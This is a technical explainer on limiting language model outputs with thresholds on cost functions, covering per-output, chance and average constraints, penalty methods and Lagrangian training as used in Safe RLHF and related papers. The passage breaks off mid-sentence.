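# Enforcing Limits on Language Model Outputs with Thresholds on Cost Functions

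## What a threshold on a measured cost requires

A cost function assigns a number to a text, and higher numbers are worse. The number can be the text's length in words or a harm score from a trained classifier. Developers limit a language model's outputs by choosing a threshold, which is the largest cost they will accept, and looking for the text with the highest reward whose cost does not exceed it. The reward is a separate score, such as helpfulness or similarity to a summary that a person wrote.

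Take a request for a summary of a news article in at most 20 words, from which a reader must still be able to answer a given list of questions. Call the article $x$ and the summary $y$. Let $c_1(x,y)$ be the number of words in the summary and $c_2(x,y)$ the share of the questions that a reader of the summary gets wrong, and suppose the user will accept one wrong answer in ten. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the request becomes

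$$\max_{y}\; r(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_1(x,y)\le 20,\quad c_2(x,y)\le 0.1 .$$

The user states each limit in its own units and doesn't have to decide how much similarity one extra word is worth, as they would with a weighted sum of reward and costs. But the problem may have no solution. For example, if the questions ask for the full names of twelve people, no 20-word summary meets both thresholds. A problem is feasible when at least one text, or one model, meets every threshold.

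The notation for these thresholds varies. In *Controllable Summarization with Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Chan, Wang and King (2021) also use a limit of 20 words as their example, but they define the length cost as the number of words minus the limit and set the threshold to 0. Other authors require a minimum on a score where higher is better, which is equivalent after a change of sign. A threshold of 0 therefore often corresponds to an output exactly at the limit, not one with no cost at all.

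### The language model as a policy

A developer usually wants a model that produces acceptable texts for whatever prompts arrive, and so optimises the model rather than a single text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text, continuing until it draws a special token that marks the end. The product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, a rule like $\pi$ that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy.

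Training that pursues the reward alone can drive a model towards text that scores well and reads badly, particularly if the reward comes from an imperfect model of human preferences. Many methods therefore hold the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before this round of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between them: it is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, write out the resulting problem for Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues that trains chatbots to be helpful under a limit on harm:

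$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them, $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference model, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The threshold now applies to an average, which is a much weaker requirement than the one in the 20-word request.

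The same problem has a step-by-step form, the constrained Markov decision process: a sequence of decisions with a reward to maximise and one or more running costs to keep within a budget. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, spell out the correspondence. The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens written so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, and the transition to the next state simply appends it. With a budget $d$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the constraint reads

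$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

In the summary example, every word costs 1 and the budget is 20, so after 14 words there are 6 left. The discount factor $\gamma$, which comes from general reinforcement learning, has to equal 1 here, because with $\gamma=0.95$ the sum $1+0.95+0.95^2+\dots$ never exceeds 20, so a text of any length would fit the budget.

### Where the number comes from, and when

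A program can compute some costs exactly, and with very little compute, by counting. Examples are length and the repetition cost of Chan and colleagues, which is the share of three-word sequences in a summary that are repeats. Other costs require a test by a second model. To find out whether a summary answers the questions, for example, a developer can give it to a question-answering model and mark the answers. Properties like harmfulness can't be counted and have no obvious test, so developers train a scorer on human judgements. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a scorer trained on pairs of responses, with a label for the preferred response in each pair and a safe-or-unsafe label for each response. The scores have no unit, and only their sign has a fixed meaning. A response counts as safe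 if it scores 0 or less.

Some authors also define costs on stored examples, without generating any text. For example, the cost can be how much less probable a known safe answer has become since training began.

When a cost becomes available matters as much as where it comes from. The word count is known after every word and can only rise, so once a summary reaches its 21st word, no continuation can bring it back under the limit. The share of repeated sequences is just as easy to track, but it can fall again when new text dilutes the repetition. The answers to the questions depend on the whole summary. Chan and colleagues compute the reward and all costs, including length, only when the model emits its end token, and Peng and colleagues do the same with the harm score. In the step-by-step formula, such a cost is zero at every step except the last. Ji and colleagues also compute their task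 score at the end, but they score safety on unfinished responses so that they can catch a harmful response before the model completes it.

### Every output, most outputs or the average

"At most 20 words" is ambiguous once a model answers many prompts and draws its answers at random. Under a per-output constraint, each response has to meet the threshold:

$$\Pr\big[c(x,y)\le\tau\big]=1 .$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this an almost-sure constraint, where "almost surely" means "with probability one". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the version for costs that accumulate over an episode, which requires the discounted total of every episode to stay within the limit. In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024) use the term "uniform constraint", and Peng and colleagues call a model that meets it "critically safe".

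A chance constraint tolerates failures up to a stated share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big[c(x,y)>\tau\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

An average constraint limits the mean and nothing else:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau .$$

Whichever constraint the developer writes down, the share of individual responses whose cost exceeds $\tau$ is the violation rate.

A per-output constraint implies both a chance constraint and an average constraint at the same threshold, but neither of these implies the per-output constraint. Suppose the limit is 20 words. If 95% of a model's summaries have 21 words and 5% have one word, the mean is exactly 20 words, but 95% of the summaries break the limit. A chance constraint does not guarantee the average constraint either. If 99% of the summaries have 20 words and 1% have 10,000, they satisfy a chance constraint with $\varepsilon=0.01$, but their mean length is about 120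 words. The chance constraint caps the mean only if the cost has a maximum $c_{\max}$, and the cap is then $(1-\varepsilon)\tau+\varepsilon c_{\max}$.

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) object to chance constraints because they count a slight violation the same as an enormous one. A limit on the conditional value at risk, the mean cost among the worst outputs (say the worst 5%), addresses severity instead of frequency. Chittepu and colleagues want to control the whole distribution, so that the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every quantile, including the median and those in the worst tail. They train with a looser constraint, which adds up the improvements over all quantiles and requires the sum to reach a set size. Quantiles that got worse do not enter the sum, so the constraint does not by itself guarantee a better tail.

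Training alone cannot guarantee that every output of an ordinary language model stays within the limit. The function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every text over the limit has some chance of appearing. A guarantee requires something in addition to the trained weights, such as a rule that blocks tokens during generation or a check that discards finished texts. This is one reason why much of the literature limits the average cost instead. Dhillon and colleagues also limit the average, and add that a constraint on every output is hard to achieve when the distribution of the data is unknown.

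Still, the three constraints differ partly in which cost is averaged. As Dhillon and colleagues point out, a chance constraint is an average constraint on a cost that equals 1 when a response exceeds the threshold and 0 when it does not. A per-output constraint is an average constraint on the excess, $\max(c-\tau,0)$, with a threshold of 0. The excess is never negative, so its mean can be zero only if there are no violations. Peng and colleagues build their method on this second equivalence. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly observes that, in reinforcement learning generally, a small change to the penalty function turns control of a mean into control of the probability or severity of violations.

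The identity also helps in reading formulas. Chan and colleagues describe their constraints as limits on each summary, but their formula bounds expected costs. This makes no difference for repetition, since the share of repeats is never negative and its threshold is 0, so a policy that meets the average constraint never repeats a sequence. It matters a great deal for the length cost in their opening example, words minus limit, because with a 20-word limit, the −10 from a 10-word summary offsets the +10 from a 30-word one.

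Papers use the phrase "hard constraint" for several of these demands. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) uses it for generation that rules out every sentence that fails the requirement. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) applies "hard" to limits that must hold at every time step, as opposed to limits on an expected total. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a condition on an expected score, as opposed to a soft constraint, which is a weighted term in the training objective. In this last usage, "hard" means that the optimiser may not violate the condition to get a better objective. The condition can still concern an average, and the only safe way to tell is to check whether its formula contains an expectation sign.

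Gârbacea and Mei define a constraint as any testable statement about the output, which includes required keywords and fixed formats such as a rhyme scheme as well as thresholds. Unlike a keyword requirement, which is either met or not, a threshold on a cost can be exceeded by a little or a lot, and methods for enforcing thresholds use the size of the excess.

### What a limit on the mean permits

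Hounie and colleagues observe that existing methods for constrained training mostly work with averages. If a cost is never negative, a limit on its mean also sets an exact limit on the share of outputs that can exceed a given threshold. Suppose the mean is at most 0.1 and no output should cost more than 0.5. If a fifth of the outputs cost more than 0.5, they alone would raise the mean above $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. The violation rate must therefore be under 20%, which is an instance of Markov's inequality.

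No better guarantee is available. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this in their Proposition 2.1, in a setting where the cost is the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's safe behaviour on each of a set of test prompts. Take a limit $\mu$ on the mean, a threshold $\tau$ above it and any share $\alpha$ with $\alpha\tau<\mu$. Let a share $\alpha$ of the outputs cost slightly more than the threshold, $\tau+\eta$, with $\eta$ small enough that $\alpha(\tau+\eta)\le\mu$, and let all the others cost 0. Then

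$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=\alpha(\tau+\eta)\le\mu ,\qquad \Pr[Z>\tau]=\alpha ,$$

where $Z$ is the cost of a random output. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$, a model could put 19% of its outputs at a cost of 0.52 and the rest at 0. The mean is 0.0988, within the limit, and nearly one output in five is over the threshold. A developer who wants at most 1% of outputs above 0.5, and who can control only the mean, has to push the mean down to 0.005 to be sure of it.

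*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which an optimiser could choose such a lopsided distribution. At each step an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Under a limit of 5 on the damage in every episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Under a limit of 5 on expected damage, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage, so neither the reward nor the average constraint favours the steady one. Yet the random policy exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of its episodes, since it goes left six times in a row with probability $(5/6)^6\approx0.33$.

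All of this assumes that costs never fall below zero. Learned harm scores can be negative, and then a threshold on the mean no longer limits the share of unsafe responses. Peng and colleagues give a minimal example of two prompts whose responses cost −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, which is under a threshold of 0, but half of the responses are unsafe. The unsafe share can be even higher, since ninety-nine responses at a cost of 1 and one at −99 have a mean of exactly 0. Peng and colleagues call this effect safety compensation, because very safe responses offset unsafe ones.

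Peng and colleagues also measured how often responses exceed the limit when the mean cost meets it. After Safe RLHF training, Llama3.2-3B had a mean cost of −6.92 on test prompts, against a limit of 0, but only 76.74% of its responses met the limit, a violation rate of about 23%. For Alpaca-7B, the mean was −12.50 and the violation rate about 9%. The same scorer produced the means and the pass rates, so disagreement between scorers cannot explain why responses exceeded the limit while the mean met it. In a further experiment, they started from a model that already met the limit on average while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the average constraint made it no safer, as one should expect, because a constraint that the model already satisfies does not push training to lower costs further.

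Lowering the limit on the average cost may not remove the largest violations. Hounie and colleagues found that it did not on a re-ranking task, in which a model orders text passages by relevance to a query and the cost measures how far the correct passage falls short of a required lead over the wrong ones. The model met the constraint by wide margins on easy queries and still failed the hard ones. Among the worst 5% of test cases, the mean cost was 120 under an average constraint and 2.4 when training imposed the constraint on each example separately. The second model also had better average performance on the training objective. A single task is weak evidence for a general rule about lowering the limit, though Hounie and colleagues report similar distributions of violations in their experiments on safety and tool use.

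In the safety task, their constraint requires the probability of a refusal to be above a set level for each harmful prompt, so it is not quite a per-output constraint in the sense above. A model that refuses a given prompt nine times in ten could meet such a limit and still comply on the tenth attempt. But the constraint does prevent a model from offsetting failures on some prompts with good behaviour on others, which matters for safety because users choose the prompts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues against average constraints on these grounds, because someone trying to break a model's safeguards will look for the cases where it fails, and its good behaviour elsewhere is no protection.

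A limit on the average is sometimes the better choice, however. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models that reason through mathematical problems, with the number of tokens as the cost. It uses an average budget rather than a limit on each response because an olympiad problem needs more tokens than simple arithmetic, and an average lets short responses offset long ones. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, one of the models averaged 3,976 tokens on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult competition, and 1,556 on MATH, an easier collection. Its mean over all four mathematical test sets was 2,462, which is above the budget. An average constraint holds, at best, for the mix of prompts the developer averaged over, and the same model can exceed it on a harder mix.

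## Penalties with fixed weights

The simplest way to keep a cost down uses no threshold at all. The developer chooses a weight $\lambda$ before training, subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, and trains the model on the difference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)\big].$$

Standard reinforcement learning code can maximise this objective without changes, because the algorithm still receives one number per response. The Safe RLHF problem above already contains a penalty of this kind, in which $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, with no limit on the distance.

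A fixed weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward a model loses for each unit of a penalised quantity, such as a word of output. Suppose a summariser's best achievable reward at a length of $k$ words is $a\ln k$, so that each extra word helps less than the one before. The penalised reward $a\ln k-\lambda k$ peaks at $k=a/\lambda$, where the reward gained from one more word equals the penalty for it. With $a=1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the summaries have 20 words. An article with twice as much worth reporting ($a=2$) gets 40 words at the same weight, and so does the first article if the scale of the reward doubles while $\lambda$ stays fixed. A developer who wants 20 words has to find a weight that produces them, and may have to look again when the model, the articles or another part of the reward changes.

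Including a threshold $\tau$ in a linear penalty with a fixed weight does not change which policy scores highest, because $\lambda(c-\tau)$ is just $\lambda c$ minus the constant $\lambda\tau$. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) derives its length penalty for reasoning models from a problem with a budget, but it keeps the weight fixed, so the budget only contributes a constant. With the same weight of 0.1, the paper's four models shortened their responses by between 11.1% and 39.0%.

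### Fixed weights in summarisers

A recent example comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, who train a small model to summarise the older part of an AI agent's working history, so that the agent has less to read. During training they hide blocks of the original history, and a second model tries to reconstruct them from the summary and the visible remainder. A judge model scores the precision and recall of each reconstruction, and the average of their sum is the quality score $Q$, which can reach 2. The reward for a summary $S$ is

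$$R(S)=Q(S)-\lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $|S|$ is its length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum summary budget. The budget enters the reward only as the unit of length. At the chosen weight of 0.1, a summary that uses all of it loses 0.1.

They chose $\lambda=0.1$ after trying four weights. At 0.01 the summaries were needlessly long, while 0.2 and 0.5 made the model drop useful information. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the agent's score on a web-search benchmark from 0.48 to 0.45, and its score on a test of long-term memory from 0.47 to 0.38. The model with $\lambda=0.1$ removes 90% of the old history in web search and 69% in software engineering. This difference may well be desirable if coding histories contain more that the agent will need. But a developer with a fixed amount of room for the summary can't tell from $\lambda=0.1$ whether it will fit.

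The training algorithm makes the price vary further. For each history it draws eight summaries, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that all eight have the same quality score. With $\ell_k$ for the length of summary $k$, and $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ for the group's mean and standard deviation, the training signal is

$$\frac{-\lambda \ell_k+\lambda\bar\ell}{\lambda\,\sigma_\ell}=-\frac{\ell_k-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

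apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight has cancelled, so in this group 0.01 pushes towards brevity as hard as 0.5. It matters only where the summaries differ in quality. Something similar may lie behind a collapse that Chen and colleagues observed with a plain length penalty, where the model cut its reasoning to almost nothing once its accuracy had stopped improving.

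Some length terms do contain a target. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) add the reward $\exp(-|L-L^*|/L^*)$ for a summary of $L$ tokens with target $L^*$. The reward is 1 at the target length, 0.37 at twice the target and 0.02 at five times the target. Making a summary even longer barely lowers the reward. To make the terms comparable, they divide each by its standard deviation on a sample of the training data, and then double the weight of the term for covering the right topics. A summary can still miss its target length if it gains enough on topics. Their initial trials produced summaries up to five times the target length, which they prevented by measuring length in tokens instead of sentences.

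Researchers have long treated question answering in the same way. Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, trained a model to highlight the parts of a news article that make up its summary. They turned sentences of a human-written abstract into fill-in-the-blank questions, and a network tried to answer them from the highlighted text. The reward was

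$$R=R_{\text{QA}}+\gamma R_{\text{overlap}}+\alpha R_{\text{fluency}}+\beta R_{\text{length}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{QA}}$ is the average log-probability of the correct answers, $R_{\text{overlap}}$ is the share of the abstract's words that the summary contains, and $R_{\text{fluency}}$ is a penalty for switching between highlighted and skipped text. The length term is minus the absolute difference between the highlighted share of the article and 15%. The value of $\beta$ was set to $2\alpha$, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ were chosen by grid search, that is, by training with many combinations and keeping the best.

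People who read the article with these highlights answered 62.3% of questions correctly, compared with 53.7% for highlights from a version trained without questions. With human abstracts, the figure was 87.3%. The comparison is small, with only 20 articles per system, and the weaker version also lacked the whole reinforcement learning stage, so the gap can't be attributed to the questions alone. No setting of the three weights can require that readers answer nine in ten questions correctly.

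In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) count the training runs needed to find a weight. Their example is an image-style classification problem, small compared with language models, in which at least half of the network's parameters must be zero. The search took seven full runs, two to bracket the target and five to close in on it. They also worry about accountability, because raising a threshold from 1% to 2% visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a weight has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. They accept fixed weights for soft preferences, and brevity in an agent's notes is arguably one.

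### An answer that no weight selects

Even an unlimited search can fail. Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt, and the limit on the cost is 1.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Reward minus $\lambda$ × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 | $0.9-3\lambda$ |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | $0.4-\lambda$ |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | $0.2$ |

A per-output constraint rules out A and selects B, which has a higher reward than C. No fixed penalty weight selects B, because B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.25 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.2. The penalty selects A, which exceeds the cost limit, when $\lambda$ is below $0.7/3\approx0.233$, and C, which costs less than the limit allows, when $\lambda$ is above that value.

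Plotting reward against cost shows why. At a cost of 1, the straight line from C to A has a height of 0.433, and B lies just below it at 0.4. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to lowering a line of slope $\lambda$ until it touches a point, and it will always touch A or C first. Ramirez and colleagues explain that fixed weights can reach only points on a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, and B lies in a dent below that envelope. To find out whether the curve has a dent at the limit, one would have to solve the constrained problem first.

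Under an average constraint, B is no longer the best choice. A model that gives A one third of the time and C two thirds of the time has a mean cost of $\tfrac13\cdot3=1$ and a mean reward of $\tfrac13\cdot0.9+\tfrac23\cdot0.2=0.433$. It meets the limit on average and has a higher mean reward than B, but a third of its outputs cost three times the limit. Random mixing makes the set of achievable mean costs and rewards convex, so a suitable weight exists for average constraints, provided the policy can be any probability distribution. However, the weight does not determine the mix, because at $\lambda=0.7/3$, A, C and all mixtures of the two have the same penalised score, 0.2.

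In language model training, the KL term breaks this tie, and the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big((r-\lambda c)/\beta\big)$. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of about 0.256 brings the mean cost to 1. The trained model gives A 24% of the time, B 27% and C 48%, so roughly a quarter of its outputs violate the limit. B is not the most likely answer at any weight. Halving $\beta$ without changing the weight lowers the mean cost to 0.68.

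### Penalties that start at the threshold

The criticism by Ramirez and colleagues does not apply to penalties on the excess over the threshold. Such a penalty replaces $c$ with $\max(c-\tau,0)$, so an output within the limit receives no penalty. Machine learning researchers call it a rectified penalty, or a ReLU penalty after the neural network function. In the example, A exceeds the limit by 2 and scores $0.9-2\lambda$, while B and C are within it and score 0.4 and 0.2. B now has the highest score at every weight above 0.25. A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives it the same solution as the constrained problem, as happens here.

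Some penalties on the excess are not exact. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties such as the squared excess typically require a weight that goes to infinity. Suppose that near the threshold each unit of extra cost brings $s$ units of reward. Under a squared penalty, an excess of $e$ adds $se$ to the reward and incurs a penalty of $\lambda e^2$, so the best excess is $s/(2\lambda)$, which shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero. Under the rectified penalty, the same excess incurs a penalty of $\lambda e$, so when $\lambda$ is above $s$, any excess reduces the reward net of the penalty.

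The result also depends on whether the developer rectifies the cost of each response or the mean cost. The penalty $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(c-\tau,0)]$ applies to every violation and leads to B. The penalty $\lambda\max(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau,0)$ applies only if the mean is over the limit. At every weight above 0.233, it leads to the mixture of A and C, in which a third of the outputs violate the limit, and increasing the weight further does not remove these violations.

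Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced the rectified penalty on expected cost to constrained reinforcement learning in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and tested it on simulated robots. They prove that a policy update with this penalty has the same solutions as the constrained update if the weight is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. A constraint's Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit loosens. It is 0.233 in the three-answer example under the average constraint. Developers do not know this number in advance, so they still have to guess a weight. In theory, any weight that is high enough works, whereas a linear penalty needs the exact value.

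### The rectified penalty in Certifiable Safe RLHF

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, applies the same idea to chatbots. With $J_R$ for the mean reward, $d$ for the limit and $J_C=\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d$ for the excess of the mean cost, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\{J_C(\pi),0\},$$

to which training adds the usual KL term. The paper's main theorem assumes that the reward never exceeds $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. If $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, then the policy that maximises the objective has a mean cost of at most $d+\varepsilon$, and its mean reward is at least that of the best policy within the limit.

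The proof of the cost bound is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy exceeded the limit by more than $\varepsilon$. Its score would be below $R_{\max}-\lambda\varepsilon$, which is at most 0. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty and scores at least 0, so the first policy could not be the best. This lower bound of 0 holds only if rewards are never negative, which the theorem does not assume. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, a policy within the limit may score $-R_{\max}$, and the same argument requires a weight of $2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$.

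Either way, the guarantee requires a large weight. For rewards between 0 and 10, guaranteeing that the mean cost is at most 0.01 over the limit requires a weight of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues train with a weight of 20, which would guarantee an excess of at most 0.5 on a cost that runs from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that they use a moderate weight and rely on experiments to show that it is enough. The theorem also describes the exact optimum of the objective without the KL term, and training does not compute that optimum. The word "certifiable" in the title therefore refers to a bound on the mean cost at a weight that the experiments did not use.

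The bound applies to the mean, even though the same paper argues against limits on the average. Pandit and colleagues justify this by arguing that enforcing the limit on each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, and that optimising against the largest violation is brittle. They are right about the largest violation, but a penalty on each response's excess counts every violation without searching for the worst one. They do something similar at test time, when they draw ten responses and keep the one with the highest reward after a rectified penalty on its own cost.

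During training, the algorithm penalizes a small batch of responses only if their mean cost is over the limit. The listed batch size is four responses per device. Four responses with costs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.3, so with a limit of 0.5 the harmful response gets no penalty. Smaller batches would make the rule stricter, and with one response per batch, the limit would apply to each response separately.

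The listed limits, −0.4 and −0.5, don't fit the paper's definition of the cost as a probability of harm, which can't be negative. If training used that probability, no policy could meet the limit, so the penalty was always active and the method was an ordinary linear penalty with a weight of 20. The limits make sense if training used the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability. A raw score of −0.4 corresponds to a probability of harm of about 0.40.

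Pandit and colleagues compared the method with Safe RLHF, which adjusts its weight during training. They changed both the objective and the cost model. The new cost model is a classifier they trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. They therefore tested all four combinations of the old and new objectives and cost models, using their own prompts and JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the responses.

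| Cost model | Objective | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted weight | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| New | Adjusted weight | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

On JailbreakBench, the full method reduced the number of unsafe responses from 86 to 17. An external safety classifier, WildGuard, ranked the four models in the same order. With the old cost model, the new objective added 6 points on the paper's own prompts and 10 on JailbreakBench, compared with 18 and 20 with the new cost model. Much of the objective's benefit therefore depends on a good cost model.

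These results are good evidence that the method as a whole works, but weaker evidence that rectification itself helps. None of the four combinations is a linear penalty with a weight of 20, so the gain may come from the size of the weight rather than from the flat part of the penalty below the limit. The advantage over Safe RLHF was also smaller in side-by-side comparisons on 1,172 prompts, where the new method's win rate with human judges was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win.

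### What a very large weight does

In theory, a rectified penalty that is already exact stays exact as its weight grows, but Pandit and colleagues found that a large weight can make responses less helpful. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. At a fixed weight of 30, every response they plotted was on the safe side of the limit, but many lost much of their helpfulness score, including responses that would have been acceptable anyway. They list the choice of weight as a limitation because it depends on the task.

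The theorems on exact penalties assume that the optimiser has the exact mean cost and its gradient, but in practice it estimates both from a few samples. While the penalty is active, the update follows the gradient of the reward minus $\lambda$ times the gradient of the cost. A weight of 20 therefore multiplies the sampling noise in the cost gradient by 20, and its variance by 400. *CSPO* names this variance and overly cautious policies as the two usual effects of large weights. Policies become overly cautious because the full weight applies as soon as a batch is over the limit by any amount, and the reward then has almost no effect on the update. A policy whose true mean cost is slightly under the limit will still have some batches over it by chance, and each of those batches pushes the mean cost further down.

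Zhang, Shen and colleagues identify another error, which arises because their algorithm evaluates a new policy on samples from the previous one. The worst-case error is proportional to the weight. They therefore keep each update small and start with a low weight, which they multiply by a constant factor at every step up to a cap. Alternatively, they rescale the estimated advantages of actions for both reward and cost to a common range. In their robot tasks, a single fixed weight then gave good results across different environments.

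## Lagrange multipliers learned during training

A linear penalty brings the mean cost to its limit only at the right weight, which is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, and developers don't know that number before training. They can, however, treat it as a second unknown and adjust it while the model trains. Write $R(\pi)$ for the policy's mean reward minus the KL term, $C(\pi)$ for its mean cost and $\tau$ for the threshold. The problem is to maximise $R(\pi)$ subject to $C(\pi)\le\tau$, and its Lagrangian is

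$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-\tau\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

Imagine a game in which one player chooses the policy to make $L$ large, and a second player, who sees the policy, chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ small. If the mean cost is over the limit, the second player can push $L$ down without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy keeps to the limit, the second player can do no better than $\lambda=0$, and $L$ equals $R(\pi)$. The first player should therefore choose the policy with the highest $R$ among those that keep to the limit, which is the solution of the constrained problem:

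$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge0}L(\pi,\lambda)=\max_{\pi:\,C(\pi)\le\tau}R(\pi).$$

Training algorithms search in the reverse order. For each $\lambda$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy achieves. This is the dual function. It is never below the best reward within the limit, because every policy that keeps to the limit has $L\ge R$. The aim is to find the $\lambda$ at which this upper bound is lowest. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the slope of $D$, which is $\tau-C(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy for that multiplier. A step down the slope gives the update rule

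$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(C(\pi)-\tau)\big),$$

in which $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the multiplier. The algorithm alternates between the two unknowns. It improves the policy at the current $\lambda$, measures the mean cost of fresh responses, updates $\lambda$ and starts again. Optimisation researchers call the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable, and the procedure a primal-dual method.

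In the earlier summariser example, the best achievable reward at a length of $k$ words is $\ln k$, so the best length at weight $\lambda$ is $1/\lambda$. The limit is 20 words, the multiplier starts at 0.02, and $\alpha$ is 0.0015. The example assumes the policy reaches its best length before each multiplier update.

| Update | Multiplier before | Length in words | Excess over 20 | Multiplier after |
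|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 50.0 | +30.0 | 0.0650 |
| 2 | 0.0650 | 15.4 | −4.6 | 0.0581 |
| 3 | 0.0581 | 17.2 | −2.8 | 0.0539 |
| 4 | 0.0539 | 18.6 | −1.4 | 0.0517 |
| 5 | 0.0517 | 19.3 | −0.7 | 0.0507 |

The first update pushes the multiplier past 0.05, the weight that produces 20-word summaries, and later updates bring it back down. For articles with twice as much worth reporting, the same rule would settle at 0.1 and the summaries would again have 20 words, so the developer can set the limit without having to work out the weight.

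At the solution, $\lambda\,(C(\pi)-\tau)=0$ (complementary slackness), so either the mean cost equals the limit or the multiplier is zero. If the articles become so short that the best summary has 12 words even without a penalty, the excess is −8 or lower. Each update then subtracts at least 0.012, and the multiplier in the last row of the table reaches zero within five updates. From then on, the model trains on the reward alone.

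### Safe RLHF and the zero point of harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this method to chatbots, using a learned harm score as the cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually asks annotators which of two responses they prefer overall. On a dangerous question, a detailed answer may be more helpful but a refusal less harmful, so a single preference mixes two judgements. Dai and colleagues collected these judgements separately. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference.

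The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The cost model $c$ learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, its loss is

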